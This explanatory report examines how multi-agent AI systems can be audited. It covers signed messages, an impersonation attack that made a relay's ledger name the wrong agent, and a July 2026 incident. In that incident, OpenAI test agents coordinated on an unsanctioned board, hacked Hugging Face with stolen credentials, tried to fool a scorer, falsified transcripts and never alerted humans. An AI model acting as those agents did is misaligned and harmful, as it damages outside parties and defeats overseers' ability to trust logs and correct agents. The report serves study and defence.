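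MLS has no role for a member that only listens. Any member can send messages, and unless the application sets its own rules, any member can add or remove others. The companies would have to program their software to reject such actions from the auditor. Chapman's draft has an option that would help by letting only one named member change the group. The auditor would also hold both companies' confidential messages, which would make it an attractive target for attackers. An auditor in one group sees nothing of another, so if the two agents opened a separate session, only the carrier's records might show it.

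Another remedy is for the companies to deposit keys with a third party that uses them only in a dispute. Neither SLIM nor Chapman's draft includes this, and it conflicts with the MLS rule that members delete old keys. If a deposited key is leaked or misused, the key for a single message exposes only that message, while the group's secret for an epoch exposes everything in that epoch. Neither key lets its holder write in an agent's name, because that requires the agent's signing key, which the companies should never deposit.

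Single-message keys would let an investigator read one disputed message without decrypting the rest. Decryption also reveals the sender's signature, so the investigator would not have to trust either company's copy. But someone would have to store all the ciphertext as well as the keys, which SLIM's routing nodes are not designed to do. An agent could also deposit a wrong key, and nobody would notice until an investigator tried to use it, unless the third party regularly tested a sample of the keys.

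| | Logs at both ends | Auditor in the group | Deposited keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read routinely? | Each owner | Each owner and the auditor | Each owner |
| What does an outside investigator need? | A log from one of the owners | The auditor's copy | The keys and the stored ciphertext |
| What could be missing? | Messages an owner leaves out | Messages before the auditor joined or in another session | Messages with a lost or wrong key |
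| What could a thief get? | One owner's log | Both owners' messages from one place | Every message whose key and ciphertext the thief obtains |

Signed objects in two separate logs are probably enough for the shop and the identity company. This approach costs little, and because the companies have opposing interests, they are unlikely to both leave out the same message. An auditor is worth the extra risk when both companies might want to hide something from a regulator or from their customers. Deposited keys suit companies that accept outside inspection in a dispute but do not want anyone else reading their messages before then.

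### What the signature proves

Suppose the shop kept the identity company's signed answer, "Accounts lock after five wrong passwords." An attacker later guesses a customer's password after hundreds of attempts because the new login never locked the account. The signature shows that whoever held the agent's key signed that answer. Chapman stresses that a decentralised identifier represents only control of a key, so the shop still needs a certificate or a contract that ties the key to the identity company.

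Even then, the sentence may be false. The agent may have read an outdated manual or described a setting that the shop had to turn on, and the signature would still be valid. The test that the cleanup subagent deleted would have been better evidence of whether accounts lock, because it tried five wrong passwords and checked the result. The signed answer instead helps show whether the shop had been told that it could rely on the new service.

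The limits on use are similar. When the shop sent the login records, it could have marked them for testing only, with a 24-hour expiry. The identity company's software would check that testing is on its list of accepted purposes before letting the records in. After that, the encryption doesn't prevent an employee from copying them into a marketing database. Chapman acknowledges that software which has decrypted a message can ignore its limits, but argues that the signed record turns "an undetectable breach into an attributable one".

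That claim is somewhat overstated. Somebody still has to discover the copy in the marketing database, which the signed object does not reveal. The shop itself signed the login records, so the signature proves that the shop set the limits but not that the identity company received them. To prove receipt, the shop needs a signed reply from the company that includes the object's `id`. The shop could then show that the company knew the limits and broke them, if it also had evidence from inside the company that someone used the records for marketing.

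## An audit record that named the wrong agent

The web shop and the identity company sign their statements because neither has much reason to trust the other's log. Agents inside one organisation all work for the same principal, so engineers may see less need for proof of who sent what. Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested such a system and found that one agent could send a message that the audit record listed under another agent's name.

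### Each agent in its own container

Clinical research groups have started to build pipelines of several agents. One agent might define a phenotype, here meaning the criteria for finding patients with a certain condition in medical records. Another checks dosing rules, and a third reviews the result. Clinical governance requires each agent to keep to its approved role, and the research group needs a reliable record of what every agent did.

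Engineers often try to meet these requirements through containment, putting each agent in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files, processes and network. Messages between agents go through a relay, a program that checks them against a routing policy, which sets who may write to whom, and records them in an audit ledger. The research group seems better placed than a Codex user because it runs the single program that handles every message.

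Alaskar translated clinical governance into four requirements. In plain terms, they are:

- **Containment:** agents communicate only through the relay and only along permitted routes.
- **Attribution:** the record identifies the agent that really acted.
- **Non-interference:** no agent can read or take messages meant for another.
- **Protected oversight:** the agents cannot get at the records that people use to supervise them.

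Alaskar derived twelve attacks from these requirements, all carried out by an agent already under an attacker's control. Each attack ran 100 times against Connexin, an open containment system, and 100 times against a hardened relay. Connexin had already passed its own verification suite.

### Perfect containment and a false ledger

| | Connexin | Hardened relay |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to bypass the relay or break the routing policy | Blocked 500 of 500 | Blocked all |
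| Attempts to impersonate an agent, read or silently take its messages, read the ledger, replay messages or reach the internet | Blocked 0 of 600 | Blocked all |
| Median delay added to a 1 KB message, compared with a direct route | 0.29 ms | 0.53 ms |

Connexin wrote the impersonated messages to the ledger under the forged sender. In Alaskar's words, the audit trail "looked authoritative but was wrong".

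The two totals for Connexin cover 1,100 runs, but twelve attacks at 100 runs each make 1,200. The paper's abstract gives no result for the remaining attack, so Connexin may have blocked it in all, some or none of its 100 runs. The forged entries show that Connexin failed the attribution requirement either way, but the 600 successes alone don't show that it failed against every attack outside containment.

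Alaskar's result is also better understood as six working attacks, each repeated 100 times, than as a 100% failure rate over 600 independent trials. The second row of the table lists six kinds of attack, if reading and taking messages count separately, and a relay that accepts a forged name once will normally accept it every time. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), which also repeated impersonation and replay attacks 100 times each, says its repeats show that the result is consistent for one construction of the attack, not how likely the system is to detect attacks in general.

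Alaskar lists an agent's ability to reach the internet among the failures of the other three requirements, though most people would call such an agent poorly contained. The claim that Connexin met the containment requirement therefore covers only the relay and its routes. A compromised agent that couldn't send patient data to another agent along a forbidden route might still have been able to send it to an outsider over the internet.

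The hardened relay's extra protection adds very little delay. Its median delay is 0.24 ms longer than Connexin's, so a job with 10,000 messages sent one after another would take roughly two and a half seconds longer. The language models would need far longer than that to read and write the messages.

### One forged message through both relays

Suppose a research group studies a drug that can harm patients with weak kidneys. Its routing policy lets the dosing agent write to the reviewing agent but doesn't let the phenotype agent do so. An attacker controls the phenotype agent and makes it send the reviewer the message "All doses are within the limits", with the dosing agent's name as the sender. With invented ledger entries, the two relays would handle it like this:

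| | Connexin | Hardened relay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that makes the request | Phenotype agent | Phenotype agent |
| Sender named in the message | Dosing agent | Dosing agent |
| Sender according to the relay | Dosing agent, from the message | Phenotype agent, from its credential |
| Decision | Deliver | Refuse |
| Ledger entry | "Dosing agent to reviewer: delivered" | "Phenotype agent: request refused" |
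| What the reviewer receives | A false approval | Nothing |

Connexin identifies the sender by the name in the message, which is a mistake because the sender can write any name there. The hardened relay uses a credential instead, a secret or key issued to one agent and presented with each request. The phenotype agent has only its own credential, so the relay would still identify it correctly if it wrote another agent's name in a message.

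Connexin probably checks routes against the sender's name in the message, which would explain how it could block every attempt to break the routing policy and still deliver this message. The message names the dosing agent as its sender, and the policy allows that agent to write to the reviewer. If Connexin does check routes this way, an agent that forges another agent's name also gains that agent's routes, and the policy offers less protection than the 500 blocked attempts suggest.

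Suppose a patient receives too high a dose and the group investigates. The ledger shows that the dosing agent approved the dose, so the group might rewrite that agent's instructions or switch it to another model, while the phenotype agent keeps running under the attacker's control. A Codex developer who finds an encrypted order at least knows that evidence is missing, but the research group has a complete, readable record and no obvious reason to doubt it. The group might discover the forgery only if it had also kept the dosing agent's own session history, which would contain no such approval.

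The hardened relay's log would reveal the compromised agent much earlier, if somebody checked the refusals. Alaskar reports that this relay recorded each refused request against the credential used to make it, so the first failed forgery would identify the agent.

### What a credential does not fix

The lack of verifiable identity explains the forged entries, but probably not all six successes. To stop one agent from reading or taking another's messages, the relay has to identify the requesting agent and limit it to its own messages. Alaskar calls this limit owner-scoped access and recommends it separately from verifiable identity. Blocking internet access depends mainly on how the containers' networks are set up.

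The ledger needs its own protection because it collects material from every agent in one place. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a general risk of central logging, because an attacker who compromises one point can read the logged data of all the agents. In the research group's case, the phenotype agent could read the dosing agent's messages in the ledger even if the relay protected every mailbox.

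*ClinGuard* (2026), another design for clinical use, keeps the ledger and signing keys in a separate tier from the one that supplies data. The institution runs both tiers on its own systems. ClinGuard also records the exact versions of the checking program and the policy that produced each verdict. An investigator could use this record to find out whether a message passed because the policy allowed it at the time or because an older program checked it badly.

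Engineers often protect a log from later changes by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone changes or deletes an entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents of different organisations, does this and also signs each entry. Neither measure would have helped with Connexin's forged entries, because the name was already wrong when the relay wrote it, and the chain would have preserved the wrong name.

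Detecting replayed messages takes another check. If the phenotype agent resends an old approval that the dosing agent wrote, the credential shows that the wrong agent is sending it. But an agent can also resend its own old message, for example to make another agent repeat an order, and then the credential is correct. A signature doesn't help either, because, as *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, a replayed message still carries its valid signature. In that paper's design, each message has a task identifier and a step number. An honest agent records each pair it accepts and rejects any message that repeats one. Alaskar's hardened relay also blocked replays, so it must do more than check credentials.

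### Which findings apply to coding agents

The requirements and the reason to care about them come from clinical governance, but the attacks don't depend on the messages being about patients. Suppose `/root/tests` sent `/root/cleanup` an order to delete the old tests and signed it `/root`. A relay that copies the sender's name from the message would make the same mistake and log `/root` as the sender. The web shop's developer would then see a careless order from the root agent in the log, and would correct that agent instead of `/root/tests`.

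Whether a coding tool has this weakness depends on where it gets the sender's name. In OpenAI's hosted service, the servers that deliver a message can fill in the `author` field based on which agent's turn they are processing, without relying on anything the model wrote. Claude Code's agent teams, by contrast, keep their mailbox files on the user's machine. A teammate whose permissions let it write to those files directly could presumably add a message under another agent's name, so it is worth checking those permissions before relying on the names.

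Alaskar's test covered one system, Connexin, so it gives no estimate of how many others take identity from message content. Other developers can use it as a list of things to test, especially because Connexin had passed its own checks. A test suite that only checks whether forbidden routes are blocked can pass even if the relay accepts any name a sender gives.

The hardened relay's clean result is also limited evidence, because Alaskar chose the twelve attacks and a relay built to resist a known list will do well against it. New attacks from an outside team that hadn't seen the list would be a much better test.

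### Signing messages within one organisation

*Secure multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sets the goal that every coordination step should be traceable to a verified agent identity and recorded for investigation. It describes five levels of maturity for companies that run several agents. At the lowest, agents share one undivided network and the receiver doesn't verify who sent a message. At the second, companies separate groups of agents on the network. Connexin is hard to place on this scale because it gives each agent its own network, but the receiver still doesn't verify who sent a message. A company that worked on network separation first, as the levels suggest, could end up with the same combination.

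AWS recommends signatures from the third level upwards, for messages that cross between trust zones or wait in a queue. A trust zone is a group of agents with similar roles, capabilities and risks. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* warns that someone could change a message while it waits in a queue, where TLS no longer protects it. The sending agent should therefore have a key service sign the message, and the recipient should verify the signature before acting on it.

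AWS considers TLS and a standard login typically sufficient for direct messages within one zone. Alaskar's result is consistent with this, because a login is also a credential. But the relay has to record the identity from the login in the ledger. If it checks the login and then copies the name from the message, the entry can still be false.

The AWS guidance describes signatures as proof that a specific agent sent a message, but its steps create signing keys for each trust zone, not for each agent. The signature on an approval would therefore show only that some agent in the zone had signed it, perhaps the phenotype agent and not the dosing agent. The company could narrow down which agent signed if each agent used its own login for the key service and the service logged every signing request. AWS recommends alarms for unusual signing, such as requests from agents that should only verify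 signatures. These alarms would catch some misuse, but not misuse by an agent that regularly signs messages.

| How the system identifies the sender | Who could forge it? | Can an auditor check it later without relying on the relay? |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the message | Any agent that can send messages | No |
| Credential that the relay checks | Anyone who steals the agent's credential | No |
| Signature with the zone's key | Any agent in the zone, or a thief with access to the key | Yes, but only as far as the zone |
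| Signature with the agent's own key | Anyone who steals or can use that key | Yes |

The last column assumes that the ledger keeps the message and its signature. Credentials are enough if the research group trusts whoever runs the relay. Signatures matter more if that person might be part of the inquiry, because a relay operator can usually write any name into the ledger but can't produce another agent's signature without access to that agent's key.

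Signed messages can also expose an agent that gives different accounts to different colleagues. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* includes a proof that if an auditor holds two different messages with the same sender, task and step, and both signatures are valid, the sender is malicious, except with negligible probability. If the dosing agent told the reviewer that a dose was safe and told the phenotype agent that it was not, under the same step number, the two signed messages would be evidence against it. The proof assumes that nobody else has the sender's key.

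### A true name on a false message

An attacker who controls the dosing agent can send the false approval with that agent's own valid credential, without impersonating another agent. The hardened relay will deliver the message and correctly record who sent it, but the patient will still receive the wrong dose.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* treats an attacker who legitimately holds the necessary keys as a separate case from its main set of attacks. This is sensible because identity checks are not designed to stop such an attacker.

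The agent may not be under anyone's direct control. In an experiment in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), a research agent retrieves a document that contains a fabricated approval. A validating agent then receives a summary without being told where it came from. The approval is false even though every message has the right sender. The executing agent can use a real tool only after it verifies a signed token, valid once and only for that task, and a separate program confirms that the policy permits the action.

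The second check doesn't rely on what the other agents reported, so it can stop a harmful action whoever recommended it. However, it depends on having a good policy. In the main tests, the policy matched the answers the researchers had already marked as correct. The paper acknowledges that the absence of unsafe actions therefore shows that the system enforced the policy, not that it could recognise danger by itself. A research group would have to write its own policy, including limits for patients with weak kidneys.

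In some designs, the software that runs the agent signs its outputs, rather than the agent itself. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), this software hashes each output and signs the record, so an investigator can prove which text the agent's operator released. The paper acknowledges that the signature does not show that the output was harmless, and the same is true of the identity company's signature.

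*PCM* (2026) goes further and assumes that an attacker fully controls the sending agent or has its credential. The agent writes its message, but a separate service adds the time and signature and logs what the agent did. PCM also distinguishes between a tool result reported by the agent and one reported by a separate program that ran the tool. Suppose `/root/tests` told `/root/cleanup` that the old tests were obsolete because the new ones all passed. With PCM, `/root/cleanup` could check whether the new tests had run and passed. They had, so the claim would survive that check, even though none of the new tests tried five wrong passwords.

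## The agents that organised on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026

In Alaskar's tests, agents could reach each other only through a relay that the operator had installed. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, and intended them to have no contact with each other. About 1,200 found a place where they could leave messages for one another and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

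*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents wrote. It is a joint report by METR, which evaluates AI models and where Wijk and Cotra work, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. Hugging Face had investigated the attack separately, using its own records.

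### A request for help

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw does not allow a break-in. The benchmark's developers did not intend this, and they estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

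An agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 had one of the impossible tasks. On the evening of 8 July, it noticed that other agents were using the same internal service and left a note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A typical newcomer was stuck on its own task, came across the list of messages, saw that other agents had similar or identical tasks, and asked them for help.

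About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What a newcomer learned

Within hours, agents had posted a method on the board for working out any task's flag without breaking into anything. They also posted a warning, because they had concluded from the paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them if they had not used the specified flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

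Wijk and colleagues believe OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. The board had spread a working method along with the false belief that the check existed. Because of that belief, hundreds of agents spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer instead of using the method.

On the morning of 9 July, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. The joint report calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] began assigning work. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big], often through other agents.

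The arrangement resembled a root agent with subagents, but PHASEONE[big] had not created the other agents and had no authority over them. Each had its own task from OpenAI, yet some gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Certain experiments were likely to ruin the task of any agent that volunteered to run them, so PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it apparently went ahead.

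The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could announce a plan and wait for a veto, or ask the others to hold off while it changed something. These rules did not always work well. One agent proposed a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

Anyone could post on the board under any name, which is the same weakness Alaskar found in Connexin. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages. By the end of the day, 19 of them had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. The only link between a key and a particular agent was the name the agent had given itself. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

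### From one question to 700 agents

The attack grew out of a few posts by different agents. Times are in UTC.

| Time | What an agent posted | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, morning | PHASEONE10841 raised the problem of access to a restricted dataset on Hugging Face | Some looked for login credentials |
| 10 July, morning | An agent called 38148c shared credentials that it had found exposed on the internet | Others tested them and requested access to private datasets |
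| 11 July, early morning | Another agent reproduced 38148c's method of reading private data and posted it | Hundreds left other projects to join |
| 11 July, afternoon | JAN183411, which had gained deeper access, assigned parts of the work | Agents specialised in different parts of the attack |

By that afternoon, about 60% of the traffic on the board was about Hugging Face. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including JAN183411, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs but could not establish the cause. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

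More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined the attack. About 500 of the board's 1,200 users never joined, but at most 53 of them were in that group. Most of the others had presumably stopped before the attack or arrived late, so 500 is not the number that refused.

Clear refusals were rare. One agent concluded that another was acting maliciously and decided to stay out. A second declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials. A third considered using a compromised account to email a dataset's owner, asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. The name of the agent that objected differed by only one capital letter from that of the agent that had shared the credentials.

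Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reason for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to report. Others raised the matter on the board, which only other agents read.

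### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had a language model tag the motives that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 agents with an interest in the scorer, 89 with an interest in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 with a wish to help peers. When it chose one main motive for each agent, about 60% wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or records.

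OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Hugging Face drew the same conclusion in a forensic timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions but had no access to the agents' reasoning. Its timeline refers to a single "agent", although the transcripts show hundreds.

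The two motives overlap, because a record of an earlier run might reveal both the answer and how the scorer had judged it. The joint report has the better evidence, although there was no time to check the tags carefully. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to steal an answer.

The reports also differ on whether agents falsified their own records. Some agents made transcripts show one command or result when something else had happened. Wijk and colleagues found such changes, all of them small, obvious tests, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps separate logs, but neither report reconciles them. The question also matters to Codex users, who have to rely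 on logged commands and results when the messages are encrypted.

### Reconstructing the conversation

OpenAI gave the outside investigators a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of roughly 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were messages. The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while reasoning. Messages were hard to understand on their own, so the investigators traced them to the agents that wrote and read them. The tracing also showed that a name on the board usually belonged to the same agent throughout.

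The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they and OpenAI traced samples of messages to the agents that wrote them, they found that the set contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then ran a broader search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, identified the likely agent for another six, and could not trace one. They estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. They discovered the falsified command results only with this larger set.

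Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping peers, deceiving humans or attacking Hugging Face. The figure of 700 participants comes from one of these searches. Simpler text-pattern matching sorted the board's entries into questions, results, files and other types.

Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It left out data, described nonexistent differences between datasets, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked samples by hand, but their counts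 of motives and behaviour are better treated as estimates.

The investigators also could not be sure that the copy of the board was complete. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to delete messages. They saw no successful deletion in the transcripts they had, but those transcripts did not cover that day. A small share of the agents' communication also took place outside the board.

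### Access on OpenAI's terms

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI investigated. The investigators could not query the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

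OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. The investigators kept the right to describe their terms and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They say it had not, except where their report notes a redaction. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their judgement calls.

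According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier called for a broader investigation that would ask whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. The complaint is fair about the scope and OpenAI's power to redact, but weaker about the evidence on the attack itself, since OpenAI eventually handed over nearly all of it.

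Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of how the behaviour began. The company reports that agents in training had left notes for each other since May, and that training sometimes rewarded them for using such improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

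### Whether passing on information is taking part

One agent could find a credential, a second could repeat it and a third could use it. OpenAI describes an agent that took a Hugging Face credential from the board and read ten protected rows of a dataset. Another agent read stolen results that others had posted on a public page, without entering Hugging Face's machines itself.

Wijk and colleagues counted an agent as a participant if it attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching for exposed credentials. The 700 participants they counted may therefore include agents that never entered Hugging Face's systems. They do not give a separate figure for agents that only passed on information.

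In practical terms, 38148c took part as soon as it posted the credentials, because it gave other agents access they lacked on a board where agents were openly asking for it. PHASEONE10841's original request is harder to classify because it started the search but provided no access. An agent that shared a general file-transfer script contributed even less directly, since others could use the script for unrelated work.

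Investigators often cannot settle such cases from the message alone. They also need the sender's reasoning, to see what the sender expected other agents to do, and the readers' actions, to see whether the message changed what they did. Both were in the transcripts, but Hugging Face had neither the transcripts nor the board.

Even if blame could be divided precisely among the agents, Hugging Face would still have no one to answer for the damage. The developers of ExploitGym had written tasks that could not be solved, but Hugging Face says they had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation. OpenAI chose the model, switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking and let some agents work for days. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they reasoned. It had not asked for the attack, since the agents' instructions restricted them to the specified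 flaw, but it controlled nearly all the conditions that led to it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded that alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended, had failed as much as security had.

### Who noticed what, and when

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no intervention at the time |
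| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced unusual network activity to ExploitGym agents and an improvised board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the old messages |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It locked the agents out |
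| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI investigated a separate alert and found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced | It stopped the test and shut down the board |

People at OpenAI had therefore seen agents using a message board twice before the attack. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know of the board or see its significance. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the new board appeared the next day.

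On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared credentials and recognised that they were probably investigating the same event.

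OpenAI says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after learning what to look for. An alert would have helped only if the response had been different from the one on 27 June.

### Why readable official messages would not have revealed the board

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. Unlike the messages that Codex encrypts, those on the July board never passed through an official channel, and people at OpenAI could read them once they found them. The board's messages would not have appeared in a complete, readable log of official messages, or in the second field that Remizov proposed for Codex.

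The two channels may still be related. OpenAI believes that training with the official tool taught its models that working with other agents is useful, and that they then worked together even where they didn't have the tool. It also reports that, in preliminary tests, Codex's usual instructions and software reduced the tendency to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of its level under the research setup. The web shop's four agents are therefore much less likely to behave like the agents in July, though the figure comes from OpenAI and the tests measured break-ins rather than secret messages.

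To find an improvised channel, a developer has to look at the commands agents run, the files they leave in shared storage and the network connections they make. Being able to read the official messages would help, but less. If the web shop's developer could see every order that `/root/cleanup` had received and none explained the deletion, the developer would have reason to look for another source, perhaps a note in a shared folder. With encrypted orders, the developer cannot tell whether an instruction came through the official channel or from somewhere else.

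## Experiments on tracing a failure to the agent that caused it

The outside investigators of the July attack eventually had nearly all the messages and many of the agents' chains of thought, but they could only estimate why the agents had joined. A developer with a complete, readable log of a failed coding job faces a smaller version of the same problem. Researchers call it failure attribution, and its two tasks are to identify the agent responsible for the failure and the step, meaning a single action or message, at which the run went wrong. In the 2026 experiments with the fullest records, the best method identified the right agent in two cases out of three and the right step in one out of three.

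### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset that many later studies use for comparison. It contains 184 failures by 127 groups of agents that were answering research questions with web searches, files and other tools. None of the tasks came from a coding benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be the run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Correcting agent i's mistake at step t produces a different run, τ(i,t). The error is decisive if

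Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs, which took them 84 hours in total. For each failure, they named an agent, a step and a reason. They marked between 15% and 30% of the labels as uncertain, discussed those cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's work.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time when it went through the log step by step. No single method achieved both scores, though they are often quoted together. When the model read the whole log at once, it found the right step less often than random guessing. In logs of more than 90 steps, every method's accuracy at naming the step was close to zero.

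GPT-4o is now an old model, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but another result may stay relevant longer. For the one group of agents with enough failures to compare, every method correctly identified which agent failed most often, even though many individual verdicts were wrong. A team could use such a tally to decide which agent to improve, but it would be poor evidence of which agent deleted a particular file.

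### Fuller records and newer benchmarks

Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records both for 220 failures and includes the software needed to run the agents again. Of these failures, 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent, so the "responsible agent" in those cases is one of its parts, such as the part that plans or the part that edits code.

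| Failures and method | Right agent or part | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All 220, full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| All 220, full record and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 44 coding failures, full record | 63.6% | 29.6% |
| 44 coding failures, full record and replay | 63.6% | 34.1% |

The model doing the diagnosis was also given the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the scores for the full record fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. The gain from replay on coding failures was two runs out of 44.

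The scores also depend on a rule about responsibility. If one agent makes a mistake and another agent assigned to check its work misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered. Under this rule, a root agent assigned to review its subagents' deletions would be responsible for the web shop's missing test, whatever the cleanup subagent had done. Another rule would change the correct answer for the same log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore accepts several attributions for each of its 289 logs.

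Another way to get reliable labels is to cause the failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures that its developers made by inserting one error into a successful run. They kept only the runs where the error changed the outcome. This makes the cause known, but inserted errors can leave traces that natural ones would not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on these labels had learned to detect where one agent's reasoning stopped. The models beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but their scores fell by up to 99 points when the researchers added more reasoning after the stopping place.

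Even with natural failures, a method can often guess the labelled step from its position if that step tends to fall in the same part of the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports only how much a method improves on such guesses.

### Kinds of failure

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, classifies what went wrong rather than who was responsible. It has 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

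| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task description, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input, restarting a conversation |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly |

Expert annotators read records of runs and refined the definitions where they disagreed. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers also built a language-model annotator to label more runs.

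Agreement was lower when other people applied categories derived from MAST. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds used four such categories. Their Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two people, was 0.62. All three marked the same point in the run in 74% of cases. The two kappas are not strictly comparable because the runs and categories differed, but a company's own engineers would probably score below 0.88.

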